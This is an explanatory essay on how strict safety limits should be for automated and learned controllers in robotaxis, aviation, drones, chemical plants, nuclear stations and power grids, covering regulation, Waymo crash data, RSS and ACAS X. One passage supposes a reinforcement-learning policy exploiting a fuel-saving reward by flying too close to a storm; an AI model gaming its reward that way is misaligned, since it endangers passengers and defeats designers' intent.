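Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The second condition can be harder to meet than it looks, because it depends on how passengers would otherwise have travelled. A robotaxi that drives as well as a careful person makes the roads safer if its passengers would have driven themselves, but perhaps not if they would have taken the bus. The government planned pilot services for 2026 and full implementation for the second half of 2027.

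The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general vehicle standards, which federal law requires to be specific and objective. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations, because a safety case is neither specific nor objective. In July 2026 NHTSA started work on new voluntary guidance, with planned chapters on safety cases and management systems. Public comments are due by 31 July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would extend the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace state rules with a federal framework.

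American robotaxis still face limits. States can grant or withdraw permits, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and the agency can press for a recall when it finds a defect. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. A driver who did this even twice would not count as careful. But no child was hurt and the violations hardly affected Waymo's crash rate, so they would not have broken a limit on average harm.

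### A formula for a safe distance

The EU regulation requires vehicles to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users. An earlier draft, quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), required "sufficient space" to avoid a collision. Software needs a distance in metres, and the best-known way to calculate one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

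RSS turns common-sense rules of the road into formulas. A car should not hit the one in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it should be careful where it can't see. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time of the car behind. The formula assumes the worst that can reasonably happen. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at B. The rear car keeps accelerating at a until it responds, then brakes at no less than b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance after that, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

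If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 10.25 metres before it responds and another 55.1 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which is a gap of about two seconds.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 22 metres. The proof that the cars won't collide holds for both distances, because it works with whatever values the designer enters. How strict RSS is in practice therefore depends on those values. A low b protects passengers on a wet road, but it leaves a gap that other drivers will fill, so the car has to keep dropping back. A regulator who approves "a vehicle that complies with RSS" without fixing the values leaves the designer to decide how strict the limit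 is.

RSS works well as a safety layer. It extends the station cleaning machine's stopping check to moving obstacles, and it depends just as much on accurate distance sensors. RSS is designed to ensure that the car never causes a crash, which is narrower than preventing harm, because it can't stop a distracted driver from rear-ending the car.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proposed a target of about 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving, a hundredth of the EU's indicative figure. They put the human rate at about 10⁻⁶ and argued that society would accept machines only at the lower rate. No test fleet could demonstrate a rate that low, which is one reason they wanted a proof instead of statistics.

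### Where reinforcement learning comes in

Makers disclose little about how they train the policies in their vehicles, and no major company has published enough for outsiders to tell how much of the software now on the road came from reinforcement learning. In 2018 researchers at the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to teach a real car to follow a lane on a quiet road, with a safety driver on board. In 2023 *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a paper by researchers from Waymo and elsewhere, described a policy trained by imitation and reinforcement learning at the same time, with data from more than 100,000 miles of human driving. In the hardest test scenarios, it failed 38% less often than a policy trained only by imitation.

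Mobileye's researchers explained in 2016 why they would not rely on the reward to keep a learned driving policy safe. Suppose a crash happens in one episode in a million, and ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1. The penalty for a crash must then be around a million, or it will have little effect on what the policy learns. But a penalty that large also raises the variance of the return (how much it fluctuates by chance) to about a million, and the algorithm can't detect the small differences between good and mediocre driving. They therefore let the learned part choose goals, such as whether to overtake, and used a conventional planner with hard constraints to plan the path.

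Some companies are now moving towards *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the decision. In October 2026, Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether such systems need their own rules. It pointed out that investigators may struggle to reproduce a fault or find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end system can still have a separate safety layer, and the case for requiring one is stronger when nobody can inspect the model itself.

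### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes the largest body of evidence on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with estimates of how many crashes average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
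|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The counts in the first three rows are derived from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are rough and account for chance in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human figures. Waymo raised the injury-crash figure for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of these crashes aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo made no correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

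Some of Waymo's other choices are also open to question. It adjusts the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is fair but depends on a model. It counts a crash as serious only if it has a police report, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one in time, so a few serious crashes may be missing. The human figures also exclude motorways. The 271.3 million miles cover several years of changing software, so they are weaker evidence about the newest version or a new city.

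Outside researchers have found much the same for injuries. A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's vehicles had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in crashes of all kinds varied more, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

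Streetsblog SF objects that beating human drivers is too easy. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but it barely weakens Waymo's result. Even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than theirs. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of 183) were front-to-rear collisions. In many of these, another driver probably hit the Waymo, since the Insurance Institute found that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

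The record provides weaker evidence about deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over this distance, too few for a useful comparison. In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, a number it estimated from the difference between two crash rates. The injury figures support that estimate well, but they do not prove a similar cut in deaths.

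### Does waiting for safer vehicles cost lives?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy that allows automated vehicles onto American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives under nearly all the conditions they modelled, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives under every condition, often over half a million more.

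A simplified example shows how waiting for safer automated vehicles can lead to more deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and automated vehicles could take over a tenth of all driving. If the vehicles start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 75% safer over five years, releasing them immediately saves about 8,500 lives in that period. Waiting until they are 75% safer saves nobody during those five years, and afterwards both policies save the same number of lives each year. Early release can save fewer lives overall only if it slows later progress.

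It might do that. In this example, the vehicles save 3,000 lives a year once they are 75% safer, so a three-year ban after an early scandal would lead to 9,000 more deaths and cancel the whole gain. The public may also expect far more than a 10% improvement. In a Chinese survey by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu, *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), people wanted automated vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

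The case of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows that the danger of a backlash is real but limited. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software had misclassified the collision, so it carried out its fallback manoeuvre and pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres. California suspended the company's permits, partly because it said Cruise had withheld information about the dragging, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis a year later. But Waymo kept its permits and continued to grow. The public and regulators punished one company, in part for a lack of candour, and did not turn against the whole technology. This makes honest reporting a safety measure in its own right, and weakens the argument that one bad crash would set the whole industry back by years.

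A harder objection to early release is that it can shift risk onto people who did not choose it. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, 20 of them pedestrians, and automated vehicles would kill 90, 40 of them pedestrians. The automated vehicles would be 10% safer overall but would double the risk to pedestrians, who may never ride in one. RAND's threshold would allow these vehicles. A fairer rule would require that no group of road users be worse off, and a regulator can apply it by setting a separate limit on harm for each group. Waymo's figures suggest that a good system can meet such a rule, since injury crashes fell by more than 80% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists alike.

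Waymo's results also change the question that Kalra and Groves asked, because the alternative to a mediocre automated vehicle was a human driver in 2017 but may now be a Waymo in Phoenix or San Francisco. A newcomer 10% safer than the average driver would prevent injuries if it replaced a private car, but if it replaced a Waymo, it would have about five times as many injury crashes. Under GAMAB, the benchmark would be the safer robotaxi already in service, and the EU regulation similarly requires manufacturers to take the state of the art into account. A benchmark that rises with the market leader could shut out competitors who would soon have caught up, so a regulator might let newcomers start with a small fleet that is as safe as human drivers and require them to match the leader's safety before they expand.

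## How strict are the limits in aviation?

Several features of aviation favour tight limits. An airliner can carry several hundred people, and it can't stop in mid-air, so if one controller fails, another has to fly the aircraft to a runway. Passengers choose to travel, but they can't inspect the aircraft or take over the controls, and the people under the flight path have no say.

Flying is also very safe already. According to the airlines' association IATA, seven of about 40.6 million commercial flights in 2024 had a fatal accident. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) put the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. At today's 75 million flight hours a year, that is about one collision every nine years. A new flight controller therefore has far less room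 to improve safety than a robotaxi, which can save lives by driving better than a tired person, and even a small added risk could make flying more dangerous overall.

### Five classes of failure

Regulators in Europe and the United States set a separate limit for each *failure condition*, meaning a particular failure and its effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all engine thrust. Engineers assign each condition to one of five classes according to its severity. The class fixes how often the failure may happen and, through the standard DO-178C, how rigorously the company must develop any software that could cause it. These are the limits for large aircraft:

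| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the software must meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much less margin for error, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
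| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |

A separate rule imposes a hard constraint by forbidding any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

Regulators derived the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour from past accident rates. They had found about one serious accident per million flight hours and traced about a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gives about one per ten million hours. They then divided that rate among 100 catastrophic failure conditions, a number that was arbitrary according to the official guidance. Because regulators asked only that new designs be no worse than old ones, the limit is a form of GAMAB.

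Aviation has become much safer since the limit was set. If every jet only just met the limit for all 100 conditions, system failures would cause seven or eight crashes a year, about as many as the fatal accidents from all causes in 2024. The original reasoning would now give a stricter limit, but nobody could test whether a jet met it. Even demonstrating 10⁻⁹ for a single condition would take three billion hours without a failure, which is 40 years of flying for all the world's jets.

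A failure's severity class can matter more than the numerical limit, and the choice of class often depends on what engineers expect pilots to do. Boeing's 737 MAX had a conventional program called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on each of two flights, which crashed, killing 346 people. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules don't allow a single failure to have catastrophic effects.

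### What Europe's proposed rules would allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety. They cover systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend them to reinforcement learning later.

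The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary for drone operators. EASA confirmed in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not permit learning in service. Developers have to retrain the system offline and release each update through a controlled process.

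EASA's earlier guidance was stricter still. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that EASA would at first accept only supervised learning, and no learned components at software levels A or B. This confined learned components to functions whose failure would be major at worst, and such failures are allowed up to once in 100,000 hours. That limit is 10,000 times looser than the one for catastrophic failures, but it applied only because EASA kept learned components out of functions whose failure would be more dangerous.

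EASA's rules are still unfinished. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not published its replies by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. Until then, makers can apply under EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that refers them to the objectives in EASA's guidance.

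In June 2026 EASA (2026) extended that non-binding guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", where a person may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, explains that developers must define the operating domain precisely and show that the training data or scenarios represent it, but that EASA doesn't expect anyone to verify every possible behaviour of a learned system. For reinforcement learning, this scrutiny must also cover the simulator and the reward. A policy trained in a simulator that never produces ice on the wings has not been trained for icing, and a reward that favours saving fuel could lead the policy to fly too close to a storm.

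When no human is monitoring in real time, the guidance provides for an independent oversight system instead. This system resembles a safety layer, and the safety of the flight would depend heavily on it.

The guidance also proposes to give credit for accidents that an AI system prevents. If a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set minimum. This takes into account that people can die if a useful system is refused. However, the benefit would be hard to prove where accidents are very rare, and a lower level means less rigorous development of the component that engineers understand least.

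Others criticise the framework for different reasons. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should not have even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that EASA gives developers little guidance on turning assumptions about operations into evidence about a neural network. EASA accepts in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" (EASA, 2026), which is also a lesson of MCAS.

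### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual applications. When a company proposes something that existing rules don't cover, it and the FAA agree in an *issue paper* what evidence would show that the proposal complies.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case in which Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, used a small neural network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the software is only level D. Collins submitted a description of the operating domain, the training data and the test results, and agreed with the FAA on how the network could meet the rules. The FAA did not relax any requirements on the grounds that the network was only part of a larger program.

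The FAA and EASA have arrived at similar limits. The FAA also wants to start with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn once in use. A joint international standard, due to be first published in mid-2026, covers only levels C and D because its drafters couldn't agree on guidance for A and B.

They differ more over evidence. The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a network and contains too little about the finished product. The agency wants measurements of the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how well the data cover the operating domain. For learned policies, the FAA has the better argument, because a careful development process reveals little about what a neural network will do. But FAA issue papers are often confidential, so other companies may be unable to learn from what the agency has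 accepted.

### ACAS X: a policy computed from costs

Regulators have already accepted an optimised policy for a task where mistakes can kill hundreds of people. ACAS X, designed to replace an older system called TCAS, warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or level off. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

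TCAS uses hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and chooses the gentlest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes a collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 times less likely if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. It works less well when people don't behave as it assumes. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS, and the collision killed 71 people. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts in crowded airspace, and a small change to one rule can have unpredictable effects elsewhere.

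The designers of ACAS X modeled how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, then had a computer calculate the best action for each situation. In the main version, the state consists of the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft lose safe horizontal separation. Collisions carry a large penalty, while giving, strengthening or reversing an alert carries a smaller one.

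The method, *dynamic programming*, works backwards. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet and assigns the collision cost to every state in which they hit each other. It then moves back one time step. For each state and action, it averages the costs of the states that might follow, weighted by their probability. The lowest average among the actions becomes the cost of that state, which the computer uses when it moves back another step. The computer doesn't need trial and error, because the model already contains the probabilities.

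Suppose an approaching aircraft is at the same altitude, and ACAS X can't yet predict whether it will pass above or below. For illustration, an alert carries a penalty of 10 and a reversal adds another 50. The last two columns show the expected total penalty for two possible collision penalties.

| Choice | Chance of a reversal | Chance of a collision | Total if a collision costs 10,000 | Total if a collision costs 50,000 |
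|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert now | 50% | 0.1% | 45 | 85 |
| Wait 10 seconds, then alert | 0 | 0.2% | 30 | 110 |
| Wait 20 seconds, then alert | 0 | 5% | 510 | 2,510 |

With the lower collision penalty, the best policy waits 10 seconds, even though this doubles the small chance of a collision. With the higher penalty, it alerts at once, which leads to more reversals. The real policy also waits in some situations like this. In others, it gives no alert just before a collision, because neither climbing nor descending would help and an alert still carries a penalty.

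The designers tuned these penalty weights by looking at the behaviour they produced in simulation, judging it on safety, disruption to flights and acceptability to pilots. The simulations used models of aircraft encounters built from nine months of US radar data. Pilots can tell whether a system reverses its instructions too often, even though they can't say how heavily a reversal should be penalised relative to a collision.

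*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes the airliner version of ACAS X as reducing both collision risk and unnecessary alerts compared with TCAS. The system gives the same kind of vertical instructions as TCAS so that pilots need little retraining. In one set of 293,101 simulated encounters in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reversals fell from 1,029 with TCAS to 556 with ACAS X, a drop of 46%. Fewer alerts can also improve safety because pilots who hear many false alarms may stop trusting the system.

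ACAS X was easier to approve than a neural network would have been. Its policy is a fixed table of numbers, and engineers can inspect the model and penalties used to compute it. It is also the last of several safeguards, after altitude-assignment rules and air traffic controllers' instructions. A system that prevents 61 of every 62 collisions would reach only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, if judged alone as an emergency function. The very low collision rate depends on all the safeguards together.

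TCAS, the onboard system that is the last safeguard against a collision, does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are close to the ground. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. TCAS had warned the airliner's crew of nearby traffic, but the plane was too low for it to give such an instruction.

Researchers have used neural networks to compress the large ACAS X tables. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes safety nets as a way to certify such networks. A safety net can, for example, fall back on the original table wherever engineers haven't shown that the network agrees with it. Replacing dynamic programming with reinforcement learning is more difficult. Katz and colleagues warn that policies learned this way are often brittle and need careful tuning, the subject of *Reward Function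 Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022). *Adaptive Stress Testing* uses reinforcement learning more safely, by training a program to find the most likely ways for ACAS X to fail in simulation, where the program's mistakes can't hurt anyone.

### Small drones

A small drone carries nobody, so the danger depends mainly on who is below it and what else is flying nearby. European rules let operators fly the lowest-risk drones without individual permission, while the highest-risk ones need certification much as airliners do. For most flights in between, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which combines the drone's size and speed with the number of people below and the chance of meeting other aircraft.

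SORA's target is no more than about one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 5 square metres. Over farmland with 20 people per square kilometre, a crash has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, so the target allows one crash per 100 flight hours. Over a city with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the chance is 1 in 10, so the target allows one crash per 100,000 flight hours. SORA's requirements for a one-metre drone are close to these two limits, provided there is little other air traffic.

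The tolerable risk is the same over empty land and over a city, but the limit on the controller is 1,000 times tighter over the city. A sensible way for developers of learned policies to start is to collect evidence over empty land, where a crash will probably harm only the drone, and apply to fly over towns once they have enough flight hours. That evidence may not fully apply over towns, though, because tall buildings create gusts and block satellite signals.

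### Military test flights

Armed forces have gone further than civil aviation by letting learned policies fly fighter aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force made 21 test flights using such policies in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within about 600 metres of it. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time, but didn't need to during the dogfights. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested an AI pilot in a Gripen E fighter, also with a safety pilot aboard.

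These flights can reasonably face a looser limit than airline flights. Everyone aboard is a trained volunteer who knows that the controller is experimental, and the aircraft flies in restricted airspace. The safety pilot can also take over, as long as the aircraft is high enough for her to recover it.

The 21 X-62A flights provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Even if each had lasted 90 minutes and none had needed an intervention, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on the intervention rate at about one per ten hours. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, so the flights didn't all test the same version. This is a reasonable way to develop an experimental aircraft, but a civil regulator would have to assess the changes before passengers could fly.

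Engineers at Turkish Aerospace are studying learned policies for emergencies, when the pilot may be disoriented or about to hit the ground. *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers impending ground collisions in the company's Hürjet trainer, using its own simulator. In *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that returns a jet trainer to safe flight when the pilot activates it. They penalised negative g, the force that lifts a pilot out of her seat. The engineers and other experts who assessed the policy preferred its behaviour to that of conventional methods.

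That preference is useful for tuning the reward, but it doesn't show how often the policy fails. A penalty only discourages negative g, whereas conventional flight software can cap it. A recovery system takes over when something has already gone wrong, so it needs stronger evidence than a policy with a safety pilot ready to step in.

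## How strict are the limits in power grids, industrial plants and buildings?

Most buildings and chemical plants can shut down safely if a controller fails, unlike an aircraft in flight. But some failures harm far more people than others. A bad cooling controller makes an office stuffy, a bad plant controller can poison people nearby, and a bad grid controller can cut off power to millions of people who had no say in its design. An office owner can therefore reasonably choose the limit on the office's cooling, while a chemical company has to satisfy a safety inspector and a grid operator has to follow national rules.

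### Cooling buildings and data centres

The best-known case is cooling in Google's data centres. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built software that advised the operators, and by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling equipment directly. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and uses neural networks to predict the effects of various cooling actions. It then picks the settings that use the least energy without breaking the safety constraints.

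The data centre's operators wrote the constraints for DeepMind's cooling software. The software checked each action against their list, and the data centre's control system checked it again before carrying it out. Operators could also take back control at any time. DeepMind reported that savings in cooling energy grew from 12% to about 30% over several months. It had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability.

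*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the controller may only have predicted the effects of possible actions and chosen the best one. This doubt hardly affects the safety argument, since neither check depended on how the software chose its actions. But it means the evidence for learned policies in cooling comes mainly from later trials.

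*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane Technologies that saved about 9% of the energy at a university's cooling plant and 13% in a mixed-use commercial building. The policy recommended *setpoints*, the target values for the existing controllers. The software removed any action it classified as unsafe and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. If no safe action remained, it handed control back to the old system.

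That fallback is much easier to justify than a recovery controller for an aircraft, because the old system had already been running the building. The harm is also mild and reversible, so limiting the expected harm is usually enough. The owner pays the energy bill and hears the complaints, so is well placed to weigh one against the other. But an operating theatre or a vaccine store needs a hard constraint on temperature, even if its cooling equipment is identical to an office's, because it protects something more important than comfort.

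### A distillation column in Japan

Chemical plants have also started to use learned control. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points, and its controller must keep the column steady as the temperature, feed and heat supply change. In 2022 a learned policy ran such a column for 35 days at a Japanese plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The company distils butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber.

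The control-systems manufacturer Yokogawa developed the algorithm in 2018 with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. According to a description quoted in Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant*, the algorithm can learn a robust policy in a limited number of trials, despite the many sensors and valves involved. Yokogawa trained the policy on a plant simulator and checked it against past operating data before connecting it to the plant's control system.

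The policy kept running for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. Yokogawa (2023) calls this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. The plant made no substandard product under the policy, and it used 40% less steam than under manual control. That comparison doesn't show how much better the policy was than a good conventional controller, and the figures come from the companies that sell and use the system. In 2026, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, presented the project as a blueprint for other plants.

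Running the policy on one column for a year provides little evidence about rare accidents. Even if it never triggered an emergency shutdown during the year, the rule of three would only give 95% confidence that it triggers fewer than about three a year. Showing that people who live near the plant are safe requires other evidence.

### Protection that does not depend on the controller

IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, sets out how companies should provide that evidence. It treats the ordinary control system as one layer of protection among several. If the pressure in a column climbs too high, an alarm gives the operator a chance to act. If that fails, a separate *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensor, logic and valve, cuts off the heat. If that fails too, a relief valve opens. Engineers may count a layer only if it would still work after the earlier ones had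 failed.

The standard requires little reliability from the ordinary control system. Unless a company builds that system to the requirements for a safety system, it must assume that the system will fail dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years). This leaves room for a learned controller, because nobody has to prove that it is extraordinarily reliable.

Suppose an overpressure accident could kill people outside the fence, and the company allows it a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year. The learned controller pushes the pressure too high once in ten years, and the relief valve fails one time in 100. The shutdown system may then also fail one time in 100:

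1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 a year

That reliability lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the controller instead pushed the pressure too high every year, the shutdown system could be allowed to fail no more than one time in 1,000, which would raise the requirement by one integrity level.

The limit on the learned policy is therefore one dangerous excursion in ten years, 10,000 times looser than the limit on the accident. Thirty identical columns running for a year without an excursion would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the policy meets this limit. Demonstrating the accident rate directly would take the same columns 10,000 years.

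Within this protected envelope, the company can set the remaining limits on commercial grounds, such as how much substandard product it will accept. But the calculation holds only if the policy and the shutdown system use separate pressure sensors and the policy can't change the pressure that triggers a shutdown. Shutting down must also be safe. Some reactions keep producing heat after the supply valve closes, so they need active cooling too.

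### Nuclear regulators on AI in control

Nuclear regulators rely on the same layering but trust the learned part even less. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) state that nobody has a method for quantifying how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest making the surrounding system reliable instead. Conventional devices can restrict the AI's outputs to a safe range, and independent layers can ensure that safety never depends on one component. They also advise using the simplest suitable technology, which will often not be AI. The paper sets out principles and has no legal force.

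In one of their examples, software with no safety function still increases the demands on a plant's protection system. An AI system analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to shut down after it, and the reactor's protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The column whose pressure rises every year instead of every ten has the same problem. A limit on how often a learned system may call on the protection system would address both.

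The safety consultancy Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (March 2026), written for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), recommends developing and testing ways to assess systems with "limited control" before attempting fully autonomous ones. A system with limited control could adjust some outputs within hard limits, while conventional monitors caught most of its failures. Adelard also grades AI by whether anyone would notice a failure, since a plausible wrong answer is more dangerous than an obviously wrong one. It warns that some safety-critical uses may never be feasible, and that restrictions can become so tight that AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment.

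Practice is still far behind these plans. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) finds few examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly for safety-related functions. The two uses ONR studied with industry were reading X-rays of welds and sorting nuclear waste, and neither involved control. Operators of most of the 94 US reactors have accepted an offer of AI for plant operations, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). However, the product it describes is a virtual assistant for staff.

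The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed more than 500 of its guides and considers its existing framework "generally sufficient" for AI. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the review still found possible gaps in 71 of them, many because the guides assume that a person will carry out a task. The regulations require physics-based models for calculations about emergency core cooling, so a neural network trained only on data could not replace them. Learned policies stay out of reactor control because no one can show what a learned component contributes to the risk, not because of Britain's especially tight risk benchmark for new nuclear stations.

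### The N-1 rule

A power grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, and switching it off to be safe would cause the harm that the controller is there to prevent. Grid operators therefore keep enough spare capacity in advance to survive a failure. Their basic rule, called N-1, is that a grid with N components must be able to lose any one of them without overloading the rest or collapsing.

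Suppose a town needs 120 megawatts (MW) and gets it through two lines that can each carry 100. Each line normally carries 60 MW, well below its limit, but if a storm brings one down, the other has to carry all 120. It overheats, its protective equipment disconnects it, and the town loses power. In a larger grid, the power would shift to other lines and might overload them too. To satisfy N-1, the operator must limit the flow through the two lines to 100 MW and get the other 20 from nearer the town, for example by running a local generator.

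N-1 is a hard constraint that requires the grid to stay within its operating limits if any single component fails. It applies equally to a line that fails once a year and one that fails once in 50 years. An average of past harm would miss this risk, because a grid can violate N-1 for months without customers noticing. The rule is also practical to check. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to simulate but 499,500 pairs, so protecting against every pair would take much more computing as well as more equipment.

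A local failure in a power grid can spread widely, as it did in the blackout of August 2003. Power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected one after another, after a software fault had silenced the alarms in the control room. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

### Where Britain's three hours come from

N-1 concerns equipment failures from minute to minute. A different standard determines how much generating capacity a country should have. In Britain, *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set this standard at "3 hours of expected loss of load per capacity year". The figure is an average over many possible years, some with mild winters and some with cold, still weeks when demand is high and wind turbines produce little.

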